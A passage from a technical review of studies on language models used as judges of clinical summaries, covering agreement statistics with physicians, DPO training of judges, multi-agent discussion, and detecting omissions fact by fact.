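Here p is the probability the model now assigns to a reply, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage. The preferred reply contained the physicians' median scores, and the rejected reply contained the same scores with one point added to each. The researchers chose this pairing to make the judge less lenient.

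For the pneumonia summary, the preferred reply might give 2 for "accurate", 2 for "thorough" and 5 for "organized". The rejected reply adds a point to each, giving 3, 3 and 6, but the highest possible score is 5. The physicians gave many top scores, and in those cases the model can learn from the pair only to avoid a score above the scale's maximum.

Llama's ICC rose from 0.332 to 0.356 after fine-tuning and to 0.560 after DPO. Learning to be less lenient can't explain this improvement, because DPO raised Llama's scores. They were typically two points too low after fine-tuning, and DPO brought the median difference up to zero, even though the rejected replies always had the higher scores. Perhaps Llama learned something more general from seeing the physicians' median as the preferred answer.

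Mixtral's scores were too lenient, and training hardly changed them. Its ICC rose from 0.733 to 0.746, and its median difference from the physicians stayed at one point too high. The training adjustments may have been too small. In the fine-tuning stage, the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) a thousand times smaller for Mixtral than for Llama, and they had too little computing power to try many settings. A single fine-tuning run took 24 hours on two high-end processors, and a DPO run took 60 hours.

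The trained Llama still did worse than several models that were only given the instructions, so this kind of training makes sense mainly for a hospital that has to use a very small model. Training may be more worthwhile with more graded material and a narrower question. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, over ten times as many as the 160 in the PDSQI-9 development set. The models only had to identify "perfect" content. They reached F1 scores of 87% to 95% on summaries held back from training, and the team then ran them on 107,000 more.

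F1 combines the share of the model's "perfect" labels that are right with the share of truly perfect content that the model finds. A high F1 is easy to reach when most content is perfect. If 80% of the content were perfect, a model that labeled everything perfect would score 89%. F1 also can't be compared directly with an ICC, so these results don't show that Hudson's models were better judges than o3-mini.

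### Models in discussion

A hospital can combine several judgments by having each model score a summary independently and then taking a vote or an average. Li and colleagues call this an ensemble, and the median of seven runs is a simple version. In a multi-agent design, the models exchange responses before producing a final score.

Croxford and colleagues tested ten multi-agent designs. In each one, a model called the orchestrator ran the discussion and gave the final scores. It was instructed to weigh the arguments, not average the scores. Some designs gave the other models the personalities of different physicians: a perfectionist, an efficient multitasker and a team player. Others told them to score high, low or in the middle.

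Discussion made the results worse. The eight designs in which GPT-4o played all the participants had ICCs of 0.584 to 0.686. GPT-4o alone reached 0.730 without examples and 0.698 with them. A group that combined GPT-4o, Mixtral and o3-mini reached 0.714. The best group, with o3-mini in every role, reached 0.768, but o3-mini alone reached 0.803 with the same instructions and no examples.

The paper gives an example of how discussion between models can fail. The physicians' median score for one summary was 3 for "organized", and o3-mini alone also gave it 3, because an event with the wrong timing had broken up the grouping. In the group discussion, the model assigned to score low gave the summary 5 because the events were in chronological order. The model assigned to score high agreed, and the orchestrator accepted their shared score without any of the models having mentioned the mistimed event.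 Assigning a model to score low evidently did not make it check more thoroughly for faults.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the groups because, to save computing power, the researchers ran each group once but each single judge seven times. But seven independent runs of o3-mini without examples cost about 14 cents per summary and gave a better result than the group of o3-mini models, which cost 16 cents. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual cost of evaluation by several specialized agents at three to ten times that of ordinary scoring. The o3-mini group was within that range, at eight times the cost of a single run.

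One advantage of the group was that its scores were about as likely to be too low as too high. Croxford and colleagues think this better imitates the variety among human reviewers. It helps when a hospital averages scores over many summaries, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but not when a decision depends on one summary, where an error in either direction can be harmful.

### Generous scores and shallow reasons

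Used alone, o3-mini tended to match the physicians' scores or score one point higher. The median difference was zero, but with five examples the middle half of the differences ran from 0 to 1, so at least a quarter of the scores were a point or more above the physicians' and at most a quarter were below. A test of whether the differences leaned in one direction gave a p-value below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

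A one-point difference in the judge's score can matter a great deal. If the hospital held back only summaries scoring below 3 for accuracy, and the judge gave the pneumonia summary a 3 instead of a 2, the false statement about warfarin would reach the next doctor.

GPT-4o's mistakes were sometimes larger. The physicians gave one summary a median of 2 for "synthesized", which measures how well a summary connects events. GPT-4o scored it 5, and its explanation cited the grouping of medical themes into an overall picture. o3-mini scored it 2, and its explanation was that the summary grouped statements loosely and did not prioritize the acute problem for the emergency physician who would read it. o3-mini's explanation is specific to this patient and reader, while GPT-4o's would fit almost any tidy summary. A hospital can look for that difference in its own judge's explanations, but one example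 can't show how often it occurs, and a model's written reasons don't always reflect how it arrived at a score.

On the test set, o3-mini agreed more closely with the physicians than GPT-4o did on almost every attribute. The gap was widest for "cited", "organized" and "synthesized", and was also clear for "thorough".

Croxford and colleagues also checked whether judges favored summaries from their own model. The summaries came from GPT-4o, Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 3 8B. For each model's summaries, the researchers measured how well two judges, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8×22B, agreed with the physicians. The two judges' ICCs did not differ significantly. On summaries that GPT-4o had written, the GPT-4o judge gave scores at least one point lower than the Mixtral judge's on 55% of attributes.

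Neither result is good evidence that the judges were impartial. The ICC in this study ignores constant differences between raters, so a judge could add a point to the score of every summary from its own model without changing its ICC on those summaries. Mixtral was also a generous judge overall, so GPT-4o would probably look strict beside it on any summaries. A better test would subtract the physicians' scores from the judge's and check whether the difference is larger for the judge's own summaries. The researchers also did not include o3-mini, the judge they recommend, which comes from the same company as GPT-4o.

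Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that only two of 49 healthcare studies had tested judges for self-preference, so there is little other evidence on the question. Liao and Chen advise hospitals to avoid having a model judge its own output where possible.

### Cost and speed

Given five examples, o3-mini graded each summary in 22 seconds for five cents. A physician took about ten minutes, which costs $50 at the $300 an hour that Croxford and colleagues assumed.

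The 22 seconds and five cents are for one run, whereas the ICC of 0.818 is for the median of seven runs. A hospital copying the tested procedure would pay about 35 cents per summary, still less than 1% of the cost of a physician. Running the judge only once may lower agreement, but probably not by much at such a low temperature.

The paper lists the cost of the smaller open models as zero, but that excludes the hardware. The researchers ran these models on the health system's own servers, which had two processors of a kind that many hospitals don't own. They ran GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in the health system's secure cloud, so OpenAI didn't store the patients' records or use them for training.

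### How far to trust the 0.818

Converting 0.818 to 0.69 for a single rating assumes that the researchers compared two sets of scores, the judge's medians and the physicians' medians, as their description implies. The alphas in the table support this assumption. When a judge has no constant bias, its alpha should be close to its single-rating ICC, and without examples GPT-4o has an alpha of 0.574 and a single-rating ICC of 0.57. If the 0.818 were an average over eight raters, the single-rating ICC would be 0.36, far below o3-mini's alpha of 0.677.

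Even 0.69 describes agreement with a panel's median, and agreement with any one physician would probably be lower.

Croxford and colleagues describe the judge's reliability as comparable to that of the physicians, who had an ICC of 0.867 in the original PDSQI-9 study. The physicians' figure averages over more raters, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. For a more direct comparison, the researchers substituted the judge for each physician in turn, then added it as an eighth rater, and found no significant change in the panel's ICC.

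A poor judge could pass this test because one member has a limited effect on a panel's averaged ICC. If seven physicians agree equally well with one another and have an averaged ICC of 0.87, replacing one of them with a judge that scores at random would lower the ICC only to about 0.79. With 40 summaries, a test could miss a drop of that size, and a mediocre judge would cause a smaller drop.

Pooling the attributes is a larger problem. The published confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is consistent with about 310 pairs of scores, close to the 320 that 40 summaries with eight five-point attributes would give. (The ninth attribute, "stigmatizing", has only two possible answers.) The interval treats these scores as independent, although a patient with confusing notes may affect all eight. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than published.

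Separate ICCs for "accurate" and "thorough" would show whether o3-mini can distinguish safe summaries from dangerous ones, but the paper's breakdown by attribute is a chart of score differences. If nearly every summary deserves a 5 on an attribute, a judge that always answered 5 would have small score differences without ever identifying a bad summary.

The choice of summaries probably raised the ICC too. According to Liao and Chen, the team produced the weaker ones by removing instructions from the prompt or encouraging the model to include false information. A wide range of quality raises an ICC, and the output of a single commercial product is likely to vary much less.

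The researchers also published ICCs for 26 set-ups on the same 40 summaries. Each ICC is uncertain, and the highest is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate because luck probably helped it come first. The finding that o3-mini was the best model is more reliable than its exact ICC, since it came first both with and without examples.

Agreement was lower on a second task. For ProbSum, a 2023 research competition, models had listed patients' current diagnoses from daily progress notes in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Croxford and colleagues had their judges grade 31 of these lists with a different rubric. o3-mini reached an ICC of 0.710, or 0.55 for a single rating, and was again ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (0.687). The judges also received a list of the correct diagnoses from medical experts, which should have made grading easier. The lower agreement may reflect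 the different rubric or a narrower range of quality, but it suggests that the 0.818 may not carry over to a hospital's own summaries.

Mixtral's ICC surprisingly rose more on ProbSum than on PDSQI-9, although the researchers did no training for ProbSum. It was 0.596 untrained, 0.641 after fine-tuning and 0.666 after DPO. Mixtral may have learned something general about grading from the physicians' scores, but with 31 lists, the gain may also be chance.

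Except for ProbSum, all the notes came from one health system, UW Health, and none were psychiatric. The models are also old (the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025), and the much stronger ones hospitals can now buy may well agree better with physicians. It is harder to guess whether examples or discussion would help these newer models, because in this study five examples slightly raised one model's agreement and lowered another's.

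## Agreement with clinicians on relevance, coherence and overall quality

The ICC of 0.818 for the PDSQI-9 judge almost certainly pools several attributes, so it can't show whether the judge agreed with physicians on any one of them. A few other studies report relevance and coherence separately, or record only which of two summaries is preferred. In these studies, agreement is moderate at best for relevance and weak for coherence. On overall preference, the experts agree too little with one another to provide much of a standard for judging a model.

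### Relevance in the Moscow radiology studies

*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* compares experts' scores with those of Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Researchers in Moscow had six open models extract from 30 patients' records only the history a radiologist needs to interpret an abdominal CT scan, which produced 180 summaries. Eighteen experts, working in small groups, agreed on scores from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, redundancy, coherence and grammar.

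The judge's relevance scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the clinicians' ratings. The abstract gives 0.69, but that figure comes from a formula that combines the judge's scores with word-overlap measures, and the researchers fitted the formula to the same 180 summaries. BERTScore, which compares each summary with a clinician's reference, reached 0.61 on its own. The judge therefore did no better than BERTScore, though it has the practical advantage of not needing a reference.

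A second paper from the same group, *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, tested six judges. It used the same summaries and expert scores, so it isn't an independent replication. It reports Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to misread. When there are only two sets of scores, W converts to an ordinary rank correlation:

rank correlation = 2W - 1

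A W of 0.5 therefore means no correlation at all. The best W for relevance was 0.76, which the paper counts as moderate to high agreement, but it is equivalent to a correlation of only 0.52. Here are the converted results for the five-point scale:

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Redundancy | Grammar and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
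| T-Pro 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.22 | 0.18 | -0.10 | 0.12 |

Every judge agreed with the experts better on relevance than on the other three attributes, although for DeepSeek-R1 and Granite the lead was small.

The experts' average relevance score for Qwen3 32B's summaries is 3.8 in one paper and 2.6 in the other. The other averages are also listed under different models in the two papers, so at least one table seems to have its columns in the wrong order. The correlations are sound only if the researchers matched each judge's scores to the right summaries.

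### Relevant to whom?

Relevance is hard to grade partly because it depends on the reader. The Moscow radiologists disagreed about what a summary should contain while the task was still being defined. Those who mainly saw cancer patients wanted the number of therapy cycles and the tumour markers, which a radiologist reading screening scans would consider redundant. Some wanted a list of the patient's medications, which others thought superfluous. If a summary of the pneumonia case included a sentence on warfarin, one radiologist might grade it higher for relevance and another lower. A judge given only the information that the reader is a radiologist has no basis for choosing between those grades.

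In *MedPAIR* (2025), physician trainees and four language models labelled each sentence in medical exam questions by its relevance to the answer. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters agreed with the trainees 66% of the time, GPT-4o 48% and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters 45%. The models missed more than 30% of the sentences that the trainees considered highly relevant. They also sometimes focused on an extreme laboratory value that was irrelevant to the question.

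These percentages are a poor guide to which model is best, because the researchers measured relevance in two ways. They used the sentences GPT-4o listed as relevant, but for the open models they used ContextCite, which estimates how much each sentence contributed to the model's answer. A sentence may contribute to a model's answer even if the model wouldn't list it as relevant. Relevance is also much easier to determine in an exam question, which has one right answer, than in a hospital record.

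Agreement can be higher when written criteria define what makes a fact important. In *ASCRIBE* (2026), a study of clinical notes in Thai, physicians assigned each fact a level of clinical significance, ranging from important for immediate care, through useful at follow-up, to irrelevant. A model using the same levels reached a kappa of 0.74 with the physicians. This fits Fox and colleagues' finding that their written rubric made models agree much more with one another about which details were critical.

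The figures in *ASCRIBE* cast doubt on its claim that the model mostly confused neighbouring levels. If its kappa of 0.74 is unweighted, the model and the physicians agreed on at least 74% of the facts and disagreed on at most 26%. The average error across all facts was 0.60 levels, so those disagreements would average more than two levels. Either the kappa is weighted, giving partial credit for near misses, in which case exact agreement may have been well below 74%, or the model made some large errors, such as treating an urgent fact as background.

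### DistillNote's nine ranks

*DistillNote* reports a correlation of 0.67 between its judge and clinicians, the highest for summaries in this group of studies, but on very little data. Two clinicians compared pairs of summaries of 18 admission notes. The summaries were either one-step, structured in four parts, or distilled, meaning that a model condensed the four parts into one short text. For each pair, a clinician chose the better summary on relevance (here meaning coverage), fabrication, and support for clinical decisions.

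The researchers then ranked the three kinds of summary on each quality, once by the clinicians' preferences and once by the judge's average scores. The correlation of 0.67 is between these two sets of nine ranks. If both rankings had been random, they would have agreed at least this well about 9% of the time.

One of the ranks was also nearly arbitrary. On support for decisions, the judge's average was 3.53 for both structured and distilled summaries, and the paper ranks the structured ones second. With the opposite order, the correlation would have been 0.50. None of the clinicians' preferences was statistically significant, including their choice of the one-step summary over the distilled one for relevance in nine of 12 comparisons.

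On relevance, the judge scored distilled summaries slightly above structured ones (3.99 against 3.96), while the clinicians ranked them the other way round. The clinicians' order makes more sense, because the model that wrote the distilled summaries worked from the structured parts rather than the note, so it could hardly have covered more of the note. However, the judge's rubric also rewards good prioritisation, which might explain such a small difference.

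### Coherence, redundancy and grammar

None of the six Moscow judges had a correlation above 0.26 with the experts on coherence. In the first paper, Mistral Small reached 0.22, well below BERTScore's 0.41. Within each model's summaries, the experts' coherence scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.2 points, about the same as for relevance. These scores don't support the researchers' suggestion that the summaries may have differed too little in coherence for the scores to correlate.

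The judge's scores varied too little. On 30 of the summaries, Mistral Small's coherence scores averaged 4.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.45, and its relevance scores averaged 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.85. A judge that gives nearly every summary a 5 for coherence can't agree closely with experts who see large differences between them.

The experts' coherence scores may also have reflected other qualities of the summaries. Their average scores for coherence and relevance correlate at 0.92 across the six models. Better models may do better at both, but a radiologist may also call a summary badly organised because it leaves out the laboratory results, even if everything in it is in a sensible order. BERTScore's results also suggest that other qualities affected the coherence scores. It doesn't measure logical order, yet it matched those scores better than the judge did, presumably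 because a summary that resembles a clinician's reference tends to be good in general.

Judges also put faults under the wrong heading. One summary lost marks for coherence because it described the patient's atrial fibrillation in detail, which is a problem of relevance. Another lost marks for grammar because it called the patient's condition serious when the record did not. If a judge did this with the invented pneumonia draft, it might lower the coherence score because of the false statement about warfarin. Its coherence score would then be further from the clinicians', and a hospital looking only at the accuracy score would miss the error.

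The low correlation with the experts on redundancy (0.14) needs a different explanation, because Mistral Small used more of the scale for it (an average of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.84). A likely cause is that the radiologists disagreed about what they needed, since text is redundant only if the reader has no use for it. The first paper gives a correlation of 0.281 for redundancy, but it prints the same row of results for completeness, so one of the two rows is probably a misprint.

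The Moscow study's poor results for grammar, among the worst of any attribute, are more surprising, because *Artificial Authority* concludes that judges agree with clinicians better on concrete qualities, such as grammaticality, than on subjective ones, such as empathy. Most of the Moscow summaries were well written, with an average of 4.4 out of 5, so a judge had few bad ones to find, and the faults recorded under the wrong attribute would have obscured those.

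### Choosing the better of two summaries

In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), four medical experts each compared 246 pairs of summaries, one by Llama 2 and one by GPT-3.5, and chose the better one or called a tie rather than giving scores. The source texts were patients' questions, answers to health questions, and online conversations with doctors. The guidelines listed coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance as criteria, but the experts gave only one verdict per pair, so the study has no separate result for any of the four.

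GPT-4 judged the same pairs, each in both orders, and a summary won only if GPT-4 chose it both times. The verdict changed with the order for about a quarter of the pairs, and the researchers counted these as ties.

All four experts agreed on 19% of the pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. The average kappa between two experts was 0.11, barely better than chance.

GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert on 83% of the pairs, but the experts were so divided that a judge choosing verdicts at random would have agreed with at least one of them on 60% to 76% of the pairs.

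Against the experts' majority verdict, GPT-4's match rate averaged 51.6% (the paper also prints 51.0%). The majority verdict was a tie for 48.5% of the pairs, so a judge that called every pair a tie without reading it would have done almost as well. The comparison varies by type of text:

| Material | Average kappa between experts | GPT-4 matches majority | Calling every pair a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
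| Patients' questions, first set | 0.05 | 51% | 57% |
| Patients' questions, second set | 0.14 | 47% | 55% |
| Answers to health questions | 0.24 | 58% | 32% |
| Several answers combined | 0.04 | 48% | 44% |
| Online conversations | 0.10 | 54% | 54% |

Answers to health questions were the only ones on which GPT-4 clearly beat a judge that always calls a tie, and the experts also agreed best with one another on these answers. The comparison is harsh, since a judge that always calls a tie is useless for choosing between products. Such a judge has a kappa of zero. GPT-4's kappa with the majority, calculated from the published shares of wins and ties, averages about 0.23, which is low but better than guessing.

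Chen and colleagues compared each of four experts with the majority of the other three. The experts matched that majority 45% of the time on average and GPT-4 matched it 47% of the time, so GPT-4 did about as well as a typical expert. In *MedHELM*, a jury of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43). Agreement among the human raters, the benchmark in both studies, was low.

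GPT-4 rarely contradicted the experts outright. It disagreed with all four of them on 42 pairs, but it called 35 of these a tie. On the other seven, it chose a summary that none of them had preferred.

GPT-4's preferences were closer to those of people without medical training than to those of experts. On the questions and conversations, it matched the joint verdict of two non-experts 64% of the time and the experts' majority 51% of the time. According to Chen and colleagues, when GPT-4 and the non-experts disagreed with the experts, they had often favoured surface detail or fluency, while the experts put clinical fidelity first. A hospital that asks a language model which summary is "better", without specifying for what purpose, may therefore get a judgment closer to a layperson's than a clinician's.

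### Averages across published studies

Li and colleagues calculated medians of 0.83 for raw agreement, 0.78 for kappa and 0.69 for correlation. These are much higher than most of these results, but they combine very different tasks, so they don't estimate how well a judge will grade hospital summaries. The two highest kappas were for grading the quality of medical images (0.88) and personalised advice on longevity (0.87). The lowest, 0.59, was for a judge of educational dialogues and personalised discharge summaries. Raw agreement ranged from 0.66 for linking biomedical terms to 0.96 for multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines.

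The medians also rest on only 13, 10 and 13 results, so at most 36 of the 134 studies (27%) contributed. Researchers whose judge agreed poorly with clinicians may have been less likely to report a comparison, and those who did report one could choose the statistic. In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, agreement was 83% with at least one expert but 52% with the majority. The lowest raw agreement in the review is 0.66, so if this study is among the 13 raw agreement results, the review used the 83% figure.

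Good agreement with clinicians on one kind of clinical text doesn't carry over to another. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), an LLM judge and physicians sorted an AI system's answers to surgical patients' questions into the same four categories. They agreed on 93% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite a study of counselling responses in which GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was only 0.48. Grading a hospital summary for relevance resembles both tasks, because it is partly a check against a stated purpose and partly a matter of taste.

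### Why the results differ so much

The table puts the main comparisons side by side. For the second Moscow paper, it gives the range over six judges.

| Study | Material and human raters | Judge | Quality | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* | 180 summaries for radiologists; expert consensus | Mistral Small | Relevance; coherence | Correlation | 0.59; 0.22 |
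| *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* | The same 180 summaries and scores | Six open models | Relevance; coherence | Rank correlation, converted from W | 0.22 to 0.52; 0.10 to 0.26 |
| *DistillNote* | Summaries of 18 notes; two clinicians | Phi-4 | Three qualities together | Correlation of nine ranks | 0.67 |
| *MedPAIR* | Sentences in exam questions; physician trainees | Four models | Relevance | Matching labels | 45% to 66% |
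| *ASCRIBE* | Facts in Thai notes; physicians | One model | Clinical significance | Kappa | 0.74 |
| Chen and colleagues | 246 pairs of summaries; four experts | GPT-4 | Overall preference | Match with majority | 52% |
| *MedHELM* | 56 outputs; clinicians | Jury of three models | Overall quality | Agreement coefficient | 0.47 |
| *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* | Answers to surgical patients; physicians | One model | Four categories | Kappa | 0.85 |

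Some of the spread in agreement comes only from the choice of statistic, so readers can't rank these eight studies by their last column. The same GPT-4 verdicts give 83%, 52% or a kappa of about 0.23, depending on the method, and Mistral Small's agreement on relevance is either 0.76 or 0.52.

Other factors that affect agreement are safer to compare within a single study, where most conditions stay the same. In the Moscow study, the correlation for relevance ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 depending on which model was the judge. The attribute being rated mattered about as much, with Mistral Small's correlation falling from 0.52 for relevance to 0.26 for coherence and 0.14 for redundancy.

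The wording of the scale mattered less. The researchers tried prompts that described none of the scores, only the lowest and highest, or every score. For relevance, no judge's correlation changed by more than 0.16. No judge reached its best overall agreement when every score was described, and several did worse. The descriptions were vague, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the evidence that score descriptions help. In the paper's example of a seven-point scale, a 6 means "complete alignment with minimal extraneous content" and a 7 means "perfect alignment with the request", a distinction that few people could apply. Descriptions that name particular errors, such as a missing critical fact, may work better, but the Moscow experiment did not test them.

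Chen and colleagues also rewrote their prompt, adding definitions of the four criteria and a step-by-step procedure. GPT-4 then matched the majority 52% of the time, up from 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Newer models will probably do better in some of these areas. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and the Moscow judges were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, in compressed versions that lose some precision. A stronger judge might use more of the coherence scale and stop classifying false statements under grammar. Medical training is less certain to help. In Chen and colleagues' study, OpenBioLLM, a model trained on biomedical text, matched the majority of three experts only 38% of the time, less often than the general-purpose models did.

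A better model can't fix disagreement among the experts it is supposed to match. When two experts have a kappa of 0.11, most of the difference between their ratings comes from personal preference or chance, which a model can't predict from the summary. The Moscow papers report only the scores that the experts agreed on after discussion. Without the individual scores, readers can't tell whether a correlation of 0.26 for coherence is close to what a second group of radiologists would have achieved or far below it.

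## Completeness and accuracy: grading fact by fact

Completeness and accuracy should be easier to grade than coherence, because a judge can settle most disputes by checking the source record. But false statements are much easier to catch than omissions. In the invented pneumonia case, a judge that reads "continued home warfarin throughout the stay" can look up warfarin in the record and find that the team stopped it. The summary also omits the penicillin allergy, but nothing in it prompts the judge to look for one. To notice the omission, the judge has to go through the record, decide which facts matter and check the summary for each one.

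Language models have the same weakness outside medicine. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test in which models compare an original document with an edited copy. The models found inserted text with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores for deleted text were 56.9% lower on average. The AbsenceBench paper attributes this to attention, the mechanism a model uses to link each word to other relevant words, which has nothing to link to where text is missing. Putting a placeholder in each gap recovered much of the loss, but a hospital could do this only if it had already found the omissions the model was meant to detect.

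Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

Fox and colleagues measured the gap for clinical notes in August 2026. They needed pairs of notes that were identical except for one known error. They could not use clinician-written notes from public collections as the correct versions, because an audit of 98 of them against their transcripts found material discrepancies in every one, averaging about 7 per note in one collection and about 11 in the other.

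The researchers therefore worked from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript, three model critics checked it, and the researchers corrected the note to match the list. They then deleted one fact from a copy of the note. Models from more than one family verified that the fact was gone and that the text still read naturally.

Deleting a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. The checking models rejected 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because it remained somewhere else or the note no longer read well. Of the 500 pairs in the finished set, 298 have an omission and 202 have added or altered content. The main evaluation used 495 pairs, including 293 with an omission. The fact is completely gone in 150 of those 293, a fragment of it remains in 86, and a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note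 in 57.

Eight judge designs then graded the notes against the transcripts. They covered every combination of three choices: whether to check faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether to answer yes/no or give a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers. To calculate paired discrimination, the researchers counted how often the flawed note got a lower score than its correct twin, with a tie counting as half, and divided by the number of pairs. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note when given only that note.

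| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags sound notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
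| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design did well on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) and poorly on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The poor results on omissions were largely due to ties. When asked once for a score covering both completeness and accuracy, the judge gave the two notes the same score in 63% of omission pairs. It scored the flawed note lower in 27% and higher in 10%.

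A hospital has no correct version of the same note to compare with, so the last two columns matter more in practice. The design with the best paired discrimination flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of sound notes, which is no better than flagging notes at random. The yes/no judges that also checked completeness caught about 40% of the omissions but flagged nearly a third of the sound notes.

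The pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier round of construction and might have been easier. An outside check suggests that this explains only part of the gap, because the best design still reached 0.827 on clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. The gap also appeared when the researchers ran two of the designs on a Gemini model, where they scored 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. However, one of the Gemini judges was of some use on single notes. It caught 19% to 21% of the omissions with false-alarm rates of 1% to 4%, so not all models fail on single notes.

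### What wording, voting and optimisation changed

The table allows four comparisons for each design choice. On average, adding completeness to the instructions raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052, asking for a score instead of a yes/no answer raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. None of these changes produced a judge that could separate single notes at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

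One change of wording improved detection. The judge in Fox and colleagues' own product had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, which is too high for routine use.

The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on training examples, has a model read descriptions of the mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. The best rewrite of the whole-note judge improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations held back for the final test. A rewritten prompt for checking individual facts scored 0.052 higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 0.023 lower on the 47 held back. A hospital that tunes a prompt on a few dozen cases will probably also find that improvements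 on those cases don't carry over to new ones.

All these judges had to answer without reasoning. When Fox and colleagues let the plain completeness judge reason first, its paired discrimination on the held-back omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670, a larger gain than any of the three design choices had produced. The range of 0.50 to 0.63 therefore applies only to judges that answer without reasoning, and reasoning models may well do better. But reasoning also improved the scores for added and altered content, so the gap between those scores and the scores for omissions did not close.

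### Asking about one fact at a time

A larger improvement came from replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with many small questions that have an answer in the text. The researchers' pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
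3. The judge checks whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent, and takes a second look at those it marked absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the invented pneumonia summary, the result might look like this:

| Fact in the source record | Importance | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Critical | Absent |
| Team stopped warfarin on day two | Critical | Absent |
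| Pneumonia improved on antibiotics | Critical | Present |
| Kidney function worsened | Critical | Present |
| Name of the antibiotic | Supporting | Absent |
| Kidney test results | Supporting | Absent |

The summary is missing two critical facts, so the software flags it and lists them. If someone added the allergy and corrected the warfarin, the summary would pass, even though two supporting facts would still be missing.

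The fourth step, the rule about critical facts, caught more omissions than simply flagging notes whose share of facts present fell below a cut-off. In a list of about 38 facts, one omission hardly changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the cut-off caught 7.6% of the held-back omissions, while the rule caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

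Fox and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from the list of facts alone. Giving the ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. The list therefore accounted for about 30% of the gain, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest.

### The pipeline and the single prompt

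GEPA had independently produced a prompt with the same approach. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and check the note for each one in a single call. The prompt did poorly until the researchers gave the judge room to reason. The judge then gave most sound notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
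| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Restated facts caught | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

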